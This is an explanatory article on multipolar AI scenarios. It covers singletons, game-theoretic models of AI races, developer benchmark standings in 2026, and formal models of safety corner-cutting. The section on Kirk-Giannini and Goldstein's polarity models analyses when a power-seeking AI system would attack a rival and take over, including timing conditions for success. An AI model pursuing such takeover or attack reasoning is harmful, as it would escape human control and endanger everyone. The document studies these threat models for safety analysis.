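# Multipolar scenarios for advanced AI, and how competing developers share information and coordinate

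## What is a multipolar AI scenario?

A multipolar scenario is a future in which several developers or states hold advanced artificial intelligence (AI) of comparable strength and none can dictate to the rest. In a unipolar scenario, one developer, state or AI system is far ahead of all others. Developers have more to lose from caution in a multipolar scenario. Stopping to test a dangerous system takes time in either case, but a developer with close rivals may also fall behind them. If those rivals carry on regardless, its caution may add very little safety.

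The most important companies here are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Several of them openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes AGI as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. Superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, means AI far more capable than any human.

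### Singletons and decisive advantages

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how a singleton might arise. According to Katja Grace's (2014) summary in *Superintelligence 7*, a project may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. It may then use that advantage to form a singleton, though it could also choose not to. For Bostrom, multipolar outcomes are all futures in which no single agent takes over.

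None of these definitions has a clear boundary. Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a moral code that enough agents enforce on one another. By that standard, ten AI companies under an agreement that none of them could escape might together form a singleton, even if all ten stayed in business. That world would be multipolar under a definition based on the number of owners, but not under one based on where the final decision is made.

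A decisive strategic advantage is vague in a different way, because it depends on the holder's surroundings. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. One reader of Grace's summary suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 by bombing Soviet cities before the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. If people still cannot agree about a nuclear monopoly eighty years later, they are unlikely to recognise a decisive advantage in AI promptly.

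### How close is "roughly matched"?

The natural measure of closeness between developers is the lead, the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. A six-month lead matters more in a faster-moving field because it contains more progress. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) tried to quantify this. He argued that several times in the last 300 years, one state could have taken over the entire world as it was thirty years earlier. If AI progressed 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution, the equivalent lead would be between three years and about four months. Kokotajlo later wrote that his original argument had made "a big mistake", so these figures deserve little weight, but the general point about speed does not depend on them.

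The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a more exact test. They imagine two power-seeking AI systems, the first of which attacks as soon as it is able. The first system wins outright, and the outcome is unipolar, if

attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose the second system lags by 15 days and needs 3 days to prepare a defence. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the defence is ready on day 18 and both systems survive. If an attack takes 10 days, the same lag is fatal to the second system. The model is crude because it assumes that attacks always succeed against the unprepared and always fail against the prepared. It also assumes that the leader always wants to attack, which few people would say of a software company. Still, it suggests a usable definition of "roughly matched" rivals, which is that the leader cannot turn its lead into control before the others can respond.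 This depends on preparation times as well as the lag, so a fixed number of months cannot define it.

### Companies, states and AI systems

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count AI systems as the poles. Other writers count companies or countries, so "multipolar" can refer to any of the three. Abraham and colleagues model a race between two countries and assume that each government steers its firms, though they note that states, firms and researchers are in several overlapping races. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) argues instead that a race can arise strictly between companies, especially where states give them broad autonomy and ignore the risks.

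The three counts can differ widely. If five companies in one country were each within two months of the best model, and no foreign developer was within three years, the world would be multipolar among companies but unipolar among states. That country's government could order all five companies to stop, merge them, or take the best model for its army. A treaty with foreign powers would add little to what that government could already do by law.

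If each of the five companies sold its model to thousands of customers, there would be five companies, one state and thousands of separate agents. Grace observes that an AI program could outperform the rest of humanity in total and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because its copies would be working for different parties and would not act as a unit. Conversely, if the systems of all five companies came to share the same goals and acted on them together, they would be a single agency under Bostrom's definition, regardless of who owned the companies.

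A developer that releases open weights publishes a trained model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with enough computers can run and modify the model. This greatly increases the number of people and organisations that can hold such a model, but hardly changes the number of organisations that can train one. The developer cannot take the copies back.

### Before and after very advanced AI

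"Multipolar" also means different things before and after very advanced AI exists. Before, it describes a race among several developers, none of which yet has the means to dominate the others. Afterwards, it describes a world in which several actors hold power, which is what Bostrom had in mind when he wrote about wages and ownership in an economy of machines. A close race need not lead to divided power. According to Grace's summary, if progress accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

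A growth curve from Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes the mechanism visible. Forethought, a research organisation, applies it to national economies that grow faster the bigger they get:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the starting size, t is the time in years, and k is a constant that sets the pace of growth. If the leader starts at 1, the follower starts at 0.9, and k is 0.1, then after nine years the leader has reached 10 and the follower 4.7. At 9.9 years, the leader is at 100 and the follower at 8.3. The leader is now about twelve times the follower's size, although the follower started only 10% smaller and made no mistakes.

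The curve leaves out two important factors, trade and copying. Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection and concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's summary, was even more doubtful about small groups. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Diffusion can also turn a unipolar race into a multipolar world if the winner sells its system to everyone else.

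The race to develop advanced AI may have no finish line. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) call the case for a definite endpoint speculative and describe the alternative as a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead and nobody finally wins. The change from "before" to "after" advanced AI would then be gradual and take years.

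### Two games

Whether rivals can restrain themselves depends on what each stands to gain by going ahead while the others hold back. Game theorists study this with payoff tables, two of which recur throughout the literature on AI races. The numbers below follow a model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a philosophy teacher's post on the forum LessWrong.

Developers A and B each decide whether to build a superintelligent system or to pause. A developer that wins the race and keeps control of its system gets 10, and the loser gets −10. If the winner loses control, both get −90. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, and if neither builds, both get 0.

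Suppose first that the chance of losing control is 5%. A developer that builds alone expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. Its rival, which paused, expects 0.95 × (−10) − 0.05 × 90 = −14. If both build, the expected gain from winning and the expected loss from losing cancel out, leaving −4.5 each. A's payoff comes first in every cell.

| 5% risk: prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
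| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

A does better by building whether B pauses (5 against 0) or builds (−4.5 against −14). B faces the same payoffs, so both build and end up worse off than if both had paused. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides building is also the table's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. An unenforced promise to pause doesn't change the outcome, since each side gains by breaking it.

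Now raise the chance of losing control to 20% and leave everything else as it was.

| 20% risk: stag hunt | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A builds** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

If B builds, A should still build, because a payoff of −18 is better than −26. But if B pauses, A now prefers to pause too. This game is called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. It has two Nash equilibria, one where both players pause and one where both build, and both players prefer the first. An agreement to pause can hold without punishment as long as each side trusts the other to keep it.

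### Which game is AI?

In this model, the switch happens when the chance of losing control exceeds W / (W + |D|), where W is the value of winning and |D| is the size of the loss in a catastrophe. With the numbers above, that is 10 / 100, or 10%. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1%. The post responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails for AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", because building such a system and using it are the same act. In the model, the threshold is 50% only for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be exactly as bad as winning would be good. Some people may think this, and one commenter on the post noted that a decision-maker who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could value winning very highly.

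The post also correctly points out that the threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, but fear of losing still matters because it raises the amount of trust that a pause requires. In the 20% table, A should pause if it puts the chance that B will pause above 44%. If losing is four times as bad, −40 instead of −10, A needs to be 67% sure. Close to the threshold, at an 11% risk of losing control, A must be about 90% confident in B even with the original numbers, so a race can be very hard to stop even when its payoffs make it a stag hunt.

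Much also depends on whose losses go into the table. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, as when faulty brakes injure a pedestrian who never bought the car. Askell and colleagues note that a catastrophe may cost a company only as much as it can pay, in which case the company will give the worst outcomes too little weight. If a developer counts its own ruin, at −10, but not the public's losses, its threshold rises from 10% to 50%. The same physical danger could then be a stag hunt for two governments but a prisoner's dilemma for two companies.

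When the risk is very low, there may be no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players earn 2 each in a round if both choose the unsafe option and 1 each if both play safe, so both do better by racing. Game theorists call this a deadlock. The players do better over the whole game by both staying safe only when the accumulated risk of the unsafe option passes about 13%, and even then each is tempted to choose the unsafe option in every round.

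Models of rivalry between states lead to similar conclusions. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma (also known as a stag hunt) because the assumptions that might make a state want to race also make the race extremely dangerous. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that adding cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. Abraham and colleagues assume that one of two countries will certainly build AGI, so the players choose only how fast to develop it. They also find that cooperation is more stable once the perceived downsides outweigh the advantage of being first.

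Developers act on the risk they perceive. Suppose A puts the chance of losing control at 5% and B puts it at 20%, and each knows the other's view. A will build whatever B does. B, knowing this, expects a payoff of −26 if it holds back and −18 if it builds, so it builds too. One confident developer is enough to start the race, and an observer who saw both companies building could not tell which of them would have preferred to stop. Grace (2026) makes the general point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that developers' hurrying does not show that it serves even their own interests.

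## How evenly matched are the leading developers, and will they stay so?

On public tests in late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are within a few points of one another, and each has held first place at some point this year. Chinese developers are roughly two to seven months behind, depending on what a test measures. These comparisons cover only released models, and outsiders probably cannot test the companies' strongest models.

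### The released models

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently of their developers, publishes the closely watched Intelligence Index. The current version, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. The tests changed during the year, so the January and June rows below cannot be compared with the later ones.

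| Date in 2026 | First place | Best models of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI, 50 | Anthropic 49, Google 48 |
| June | Anthropic | nearly 5 points behind, or more |
| 27 October | Anthropic, 58 | OpenAI 57, Google 50 |
| 28 October | Google, 59 | Anthropic 58, OpenAI 57 |
| 18 November | Anthropic | OpenAI 62, Google 61 |

The January scores appear in The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is the latest leader. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on 17 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A day later, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. It ranked third, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

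The order of the leading developers can change in under two months. In early September, Google's best model was in tenth place, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Before Gemini 4 came out, SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* put Google's odds of reaching the top again at zero. By 28 October, Google was back in first place, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). A list of the serious contenders made in early September could easily have left Google out.

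Differences of a point or two mean little. Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 4 Carbon 59 points at launch and 60 three weeks later, while Claude Opus 5.5 moved from 58 to 59. The choice of tests matters much more. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) at the end of September. Four weeks later, on a new set of tests, Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.

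A single score also doesn't show what each model is good at. In October, six models from five companies, one of them Chinese, each came first on at least one of the nine tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a separate set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but found it weak at software engineering.

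The score also doesn't account for cost. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its lowest effort setting and 58 on its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is far larger than the gap between the three companies' scores.

### Chinese and open-weight models

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag behind closed models is a rough guide to China's lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until the next release and then drops, so any single figure depends on when it is measured. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days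 behind.

Even the 64-day lag slightly overstates how far behind Moonshot was, because Artificial Analysis had published results for Kimi K3.1 Pro by 27 October, eight days before anyone could download it.

Other methods give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months for hacking and other cybersecurity skills. Trends over several years are even harder to measure. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made, so it is a mistake to apply one fixed set to all past models. Once both sides score close to 100% on an old test, it no longer shows the gap between them.

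### Computing capacity

China is much further behind in computing power. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are weaker models. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China has only three of the roughly 60 largest.

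These figures have gaps too. The largest data centres hold only about 27% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch's country shares rely mainly on customs records, which show where chips are delivered but not who rents them. Chip totals also don't capture improvements in how developers use the chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much in a year as its raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold.

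Comparisons between companies are even less certain. Our World in Data reported in December that GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimated training computation of any model, and that the top seven models come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic is missing from that list, although it leads the Intelligence Index. Anthropic may get better results from less computing power, or its largest models may have no estimate. About half of the notable models in the database lack one, including many of the newest and best.

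### Models the companies keep inside

Release dates are a poor guide to when a developer reached a given capability. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some people at the companies wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

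The article's sources are anonymous, and it gives no test scores to show how large the gap is. Still, there is public evidence that a gap exists. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Neither company denied having stronger models. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

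Developers were already holding back models in August. Anthropic said its staff used a model called "Model 2" heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company called it exploratory and had no plans to release it. The same month, OpenAI delayed Astra because it could not rule out dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). When OpenAI announced a broad release in September, it initially limited the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

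The effect on the lead is easy to write down. For any two developers A and B,

A's true lead = A's lead by release date + A's delay − B's delay,

where "delay" is the time between reaching a capability and releasing it. Suppose A reaches some level in March and releases its model in September, while B gets there in June and releases in July. By release date, A is two months behind. In fact it was three months ahead (−2 + 6 − 1 = 3).

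An outsider who knows only that each delay is between zero and six months could misjudge the gap between two companies by up to six months in either direction. That is far more than the few weeks between the latest releases of the three leading companies, so public evidence cannot show which of them is ahead, or even whether the race is close. Rivals face much the same uncertainty about one another, which affects how far each will hold back.

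### What keeps developers level

Developers who are behind can build on models that others publish. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists 18 important open-weight releases between February 2023 and August 2026, and anyone with enough computers could build on them. However, Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires, so followers get a finished model but only part of the method used to make it.

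Staff take know-how with them when they change employers. SemiAnalysis blamed Google's slump partly on many departures from its reinforcement learning teams, which train models by rewarding successful attempts. That is evidence that the departures hurt Google, but it doesn't show how much the next employers gained. Staff movement narrows the gap between developers only if people leave the leader for its followers, and widens it if they all join the leader.

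A developer can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique known as distillation. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model along with smaller models, which it had made by training open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of training on the answers of American models, but it is hard to tell from outside how much this helped. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a rival usually cannot begin until that model is released.

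Shared chip suppliers keep the American developers close to one another, but they also help the American government keep China behind. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, and no American developer has a separate supply chain that could put it ahead of the others. American export controls restrict what Chinese developers can buy from the same suppliers.

### What pulls developers apart

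The leader may be able to use its best model to build the next one. Anthropic's heavy use of Model 2 is direct evidence that developers try this with models nobody else has. The evidence that this widens the lead is much weaker, since Anthropic described only a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. But even a modest effect would add up. If an internal model lets the leader advance 20% faster than its follower, a three-month lead grows to 5.4 months after a year.

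Computing power could also become more concentrated. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, about 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold is less than a year old, so a company that outbids its rivals for a year or two could end up with a large share of the total. *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, reports a forecast by SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable AI computing power by 2028. That would leave two developers level with each other and well ahead of everyone else. One reason for caution about this forecast is that Patel's firm previously dismissed Google as a contender.

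Secrecy weakens most of the forces that help followers catch up. Rivals cannot download an unreleased model or train on its answers, and they may not know what it can do. If the leading companies decided to keep their best models internal, as some of their staff have suggested, followers would have much less to copy and the lead could widen, even if the companies adopted the policy for safety reasons.

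So far, neither set of forces clearly dominates. By Raschka's count, the main open-weight releases were 71 days behind in mid-2024 (Llama 3.1), 130 in January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1), 95 in July 2026 (Kimi K3) and 64 in November 2026. These figures show no obvious trend, and they don't cover internal models, where secrecy and automated research would have most of their effect.

### What is a three-month lead worth?

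If capability doubles every T months, a lead of L months makes the leader's capability larger than the follower's by a factor of

2^(L/T).

With a doubling time of six months, a three-month lead puts a developer ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead becomes a factor of 8. Mozilla's report estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models can. With a one-month doubling time, the same lag would mean tasks 21 times as long.

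All this assumes the lag stays the same in months while everything else speeds up. It might if the lag comes from building data centres, which AI cannot yet speed up much. But if it comes from the time a follower needs to work out the leader's methods, the follower's own AI may shorten that too. If the follower always stayed half a doubling behind, a three-month gap could shrink to about two weeks while the ratio remained 1.4.

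An eightfold lead in capability does not necessarily give a developer eight times the power. A follower with eight times as many computers could run more copies of its weaker model and make up much of the difference on work that can be split into parts, though extra copies would not help with a problem that the weaker model cannot solve at all. A leader also still needs factories, laboratories and armies for most kinds of power, and these change far more slowly than software. But a small lead might be enough in a narrow area such as hacking, where an attacker may need only one software flaw that the defender has missed.

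In Bostrom's example of a decisive lead, progress speeds up once an AI drives most of its own improvement. The leading project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to that point, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. A rival starts six months later and follows the same path, so it doesn't reach the faster phase until month 15, three months after the leader finishes in month 12. Bostrom considers that gap enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

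### The polarity models

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree with this in their draft paper *The polarity problem*. In their basic model, described earlier, one system wins outright if its attack time is shorter than its rival's lag plus defence time. Both systems first go through a takeoff, the period in which a new system gains the freedom and ability to act. Takeoff takes equally long for both, so it cancels out of the comparison, even if it is slow at first and fast later.

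Nobody knows how long the lag, an attack or a defence would last, so the model uses probabilities based on guesses. In one example, lags last months, attacks and defences take days, and a defence takes about half as long as an attack. The example assumes a 90% chance that the lag is the longest of the three and a 2% chance that the defence is. The leader wins in all of those cases, so the chance of a single winner is at least 92%. In the remaining 8%, there may or may not be a single winner. These inputs are only illustrations, but they show how likely the leader is to win in this model when attacks are quick.

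In the earlier example of a 30-day attack, the lag was 15 days and the defence time was 3 days. If those figures are averages, with standard deviations of 3 days for the attack and the lag and 1 day for the defence, the chance of a single winner is only about 0.3%. If the standard deviations were three times as large, the chance would rise to about 18% with the same averages. These durations are in reality very uncertain, so confident predictions in either direction are hard to justify.

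The authors expect attack to be faster than defence, at least at first. If each side has the resources to find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. A defender with enough resources to find nearly every flaw is much safer. Slowing both sides down can also help the defender. Suppose the leader needs 100 units of time to attack, while the defender needs 50 to prepare its defence but starts 51 units later. The defence is ready at 101, just too late. If scarce resources make attack and defence each take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 units and the defence is ready at 126, so the defender survives.

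A richer version lets the leader decide whether an attack is worth it. Write V for the value of winning, N for the value of leaving the rival alone and F for the value of a failed attack. The leader attacks if its chance of success is greater than

(N − F) / (V − F).

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the leader, not attacking is worth 60, and a failed attack is worth 40. A 34% chance of success is then enough to make attacking worthwhile. If a failed attack would instead be worth −80, because it would bring retaliation and end profitable trade, the leader needs a chance of at least 78%. The authors conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

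Doubt about who is ahead also discourages attacks. A system that estimates it is equally likely to be six months ahead or six months behind has to consider that its rival may strike first, which makes defence more attractive. Additional rivals also discourage attacks, because the leader must beat all of them. A leader with an independent 92% chance of beating each of four rivals would have only a 72% chance of beating all four.

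### Objections to the models

The authors discuss several weaknesses themselves. One is that their systems never bargain, although both sides might do better by dividing the gains than by fighting. They reply with the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational parties may still fight if they have reasons to lie about their strength or cannot trust each other to keep a deal. For example, a follower that makes concessions today has no guarantee that the leader won't attack tomorrow. But the authors accept that large gains from trade could keep the leader to its word, which would favour a multipolar outcome.

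Another weakness is that the outcome of an attack depends only on timing. Economists who study conflict usually make victory a matter of probability instead. One of their formulas, which the paper suggests as an extension, gives the leader a chance of

C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m),

where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that each side puts into the conflict and m is how strongly an advantage in it affects the result. The authors suggest that capability could take the place of computing power. With m equal to 1, a capability ratio of 1.4 gives the leader a 59% chance of winning, and a ratio of 8 gives it 89%. With m equal to 2, the chances are 67% and 98%. The speed of takeoff matters again in this version, as the authors concede, and so Bostrom's example regains much of its force.

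The assumption that both systems develop at the same speed is also doubtful. Safety measures may slow a system's development, so a less careful rival could start later and still be ready first. The model also allows only one round of conflict, whereas real rivals might recover and try again.

The model also leaves out governments, which is a problem when applying it to today's companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all operate under American law, and if one company's system attacked another's, the US government would step in, with far more force at its disposal than any of them. The model fits better if the systems have escaped human control or belong to rival states.

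Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want to make multipolar outcomes more likely because they consider them safer, which is a separate question from how likely they are now. One way is to increase the number of projects, since more competitors mean shorter lags between them. They hesitate to recommend this because each additional project also makes it harder for humanity to decide not to build advanced AI at all.

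## Why might competition make developers take more risk?

Close rivals make it harder for any one developer to dominate, but they also give one another a reason to cut corners. When two developers are nearly level, doing slightly less safety work can decide which of them finishes first. In several formal models, this pressure makes developers as a group less careful than they would jointly choose to be. The size of the effect depends on whether safety work slows development, whether finishing first brings an advantage, and whether a disaster would harm everyone.

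### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. Every bit of safety therefore costs a team an equal amount of progress.

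After that, only the winner's safety matters. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

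Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can let the leader win, which gives the follower an expected payoff of s(1 − e). Or it can undercut the leader. To do that, it has to make up the gap as well as match the leader's risk, so its own safety must fall to just below s − Δ. It then wins, with an expected payoff of about s − Δ. The follower is indifferent between the two when

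s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

In the paper, the leader's safety level equals the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any safer, the follower would overtake it. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. The follower could catch up only by dropping all its precautions, which would guarantee a disaster and give it a payoff of 0, the same as it gets if the leader succeeds. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The follower would then have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to catch up, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.2, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5).

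The more capable team wins in every case. The race changes only how dangerous the winning AI is.

To find the overall risk, the paper draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking, because a team that drops all its precautions still adds only 1 to its score. The paper's formula gives these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
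|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, enmity 1 | 67% | 83% |
| µ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| µ = 4, enmity 1 | 23% | 45% |
| µ = 4, enmity 0.5 | 12% | 27% |

Extra teams raise the risk because they narrow the leader's margin. When µ is 1, the leader's average margin over the second team is a third with two teams but only a sixth with five. Greater differences in skill lower the risk because they spread the teams out. When µ is close to 0, no team takes any precautions.

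All these figures are for teams that know one another's capability. If each team knows only its own, and capability matters enough, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

### When the winner is uncertain

The model's harshest results come from its scoring rule. Since the smallest difference in score decides the race, a follower can go from certain defeat to certain victory by giving up slightly more safety. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 post on LessWrong, objects that a less reckless developer might get lucky and finish first anyway. If each side has only some chance of winning, a developer should cut safety only when

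(relative fall in its chance of a safe outcome) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < relative loss if the rival wins.

In a race between two evenly matched developers, each might have a 50% chance of winning, an 80% chance that its AI would be safe, and an enmity of 0.5, meaning that it values a rival's win half as much as its own. If one developer cuts its safety to 76%, a relative fall of 5%, it benefits only if its chance of winning rises by about 10% in relative terms, to a little over 55%. With an enmity of 1, a rise to a little over 52.5% is enough.

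In this version, enmity still makes developers less careful, but they stop cutting safety work once further cuts would add too little to their chances of winning. In practice, the incentive to cut depends on how much a given cut improves a developer's position. Skipping a month of tests may matter a great deal when rivals release models weeks apart, but hardly at all when one of them is a year ahead.

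### Gan's model of speed

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) analyzes how fast developers will go when each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. The race covers a "takeoff period", from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A slower developer reaches each stage later, when safety researchers have had more time to learn how to make such models safe.

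A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future value of all of them. If no catastrophe happens, every developer keeps a valuable business, and one of them also wins commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning it. With Gan's numbers, a developer one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of becoming the leader, compared with a one-third chance if all three are level.

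Each developer keeps slowing down as long as another month of delay removes enough danger to be worth the wait. For N developers, "enough" means at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, or how much value a payoff loses when it comes a month later. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain.

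The first part of the formula contains the hazard externality, the part of the risk a developer ignores because it falls on others. When one of three developers speeds up, it endangers the value of all three companies but counts only its own. Delay must therefore remove three times as much danger before that developer considers it worthwhile. The second part comes from the contest, because a developer that arrives a month earlier takes some of its rivals' chances of winning. That developer gains, but the industry as a whole does not, since someone wins the prize in any case.

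A common rule, a limit that binds every developer at once, removes both effects. No developer gets ahead of another, and the developers together bear all the danger they create for one another, so the threshold falls to r.

For three developers, Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5:

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%.

Gan rounds this to 8.3%, about 33 times the threshold under a common rule. These percentages measure cumulative hazard, H. The corresponding probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), which is almost equal to H when H is small.

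With two or four developers, π changes too. Gan makes the prize worth three times as much as one developer's remaining business, so π is 3/(3 + N), or 0.6 for two developers and 0.43 for four. The thresholds are then

2 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 1 × 0.6 = 5.0%

4 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 3 × 0.43 = 10.6%.

| | Two racing | Three racing | Four racing | Three under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold per month | 5.0% | 8.3% | 10.6% | 0.25% |
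| Computing power spent on capability | 11% | 50% | 95% | 0.06% |
| Takeoff period | 28 months | 18 months | 15 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 53% | 75% | 81% | 6% |

Four developers would go faster still if they could, but the model reserves 5% of computing power for safety research.

### How much of this is assumed?

Gan's central comparison is between a race that takes 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe and a common rule that takes 69 months with a 6% chance. Gan takes the figures for the race as inputs from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026, which gives them "for the sake of example". The three companies come from the same passage, as does a 40% risk under a regime in which outside assessors limit how much danger each company may create. Gan uses the 40% figure to work out how quickly safety research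 reduces risk.

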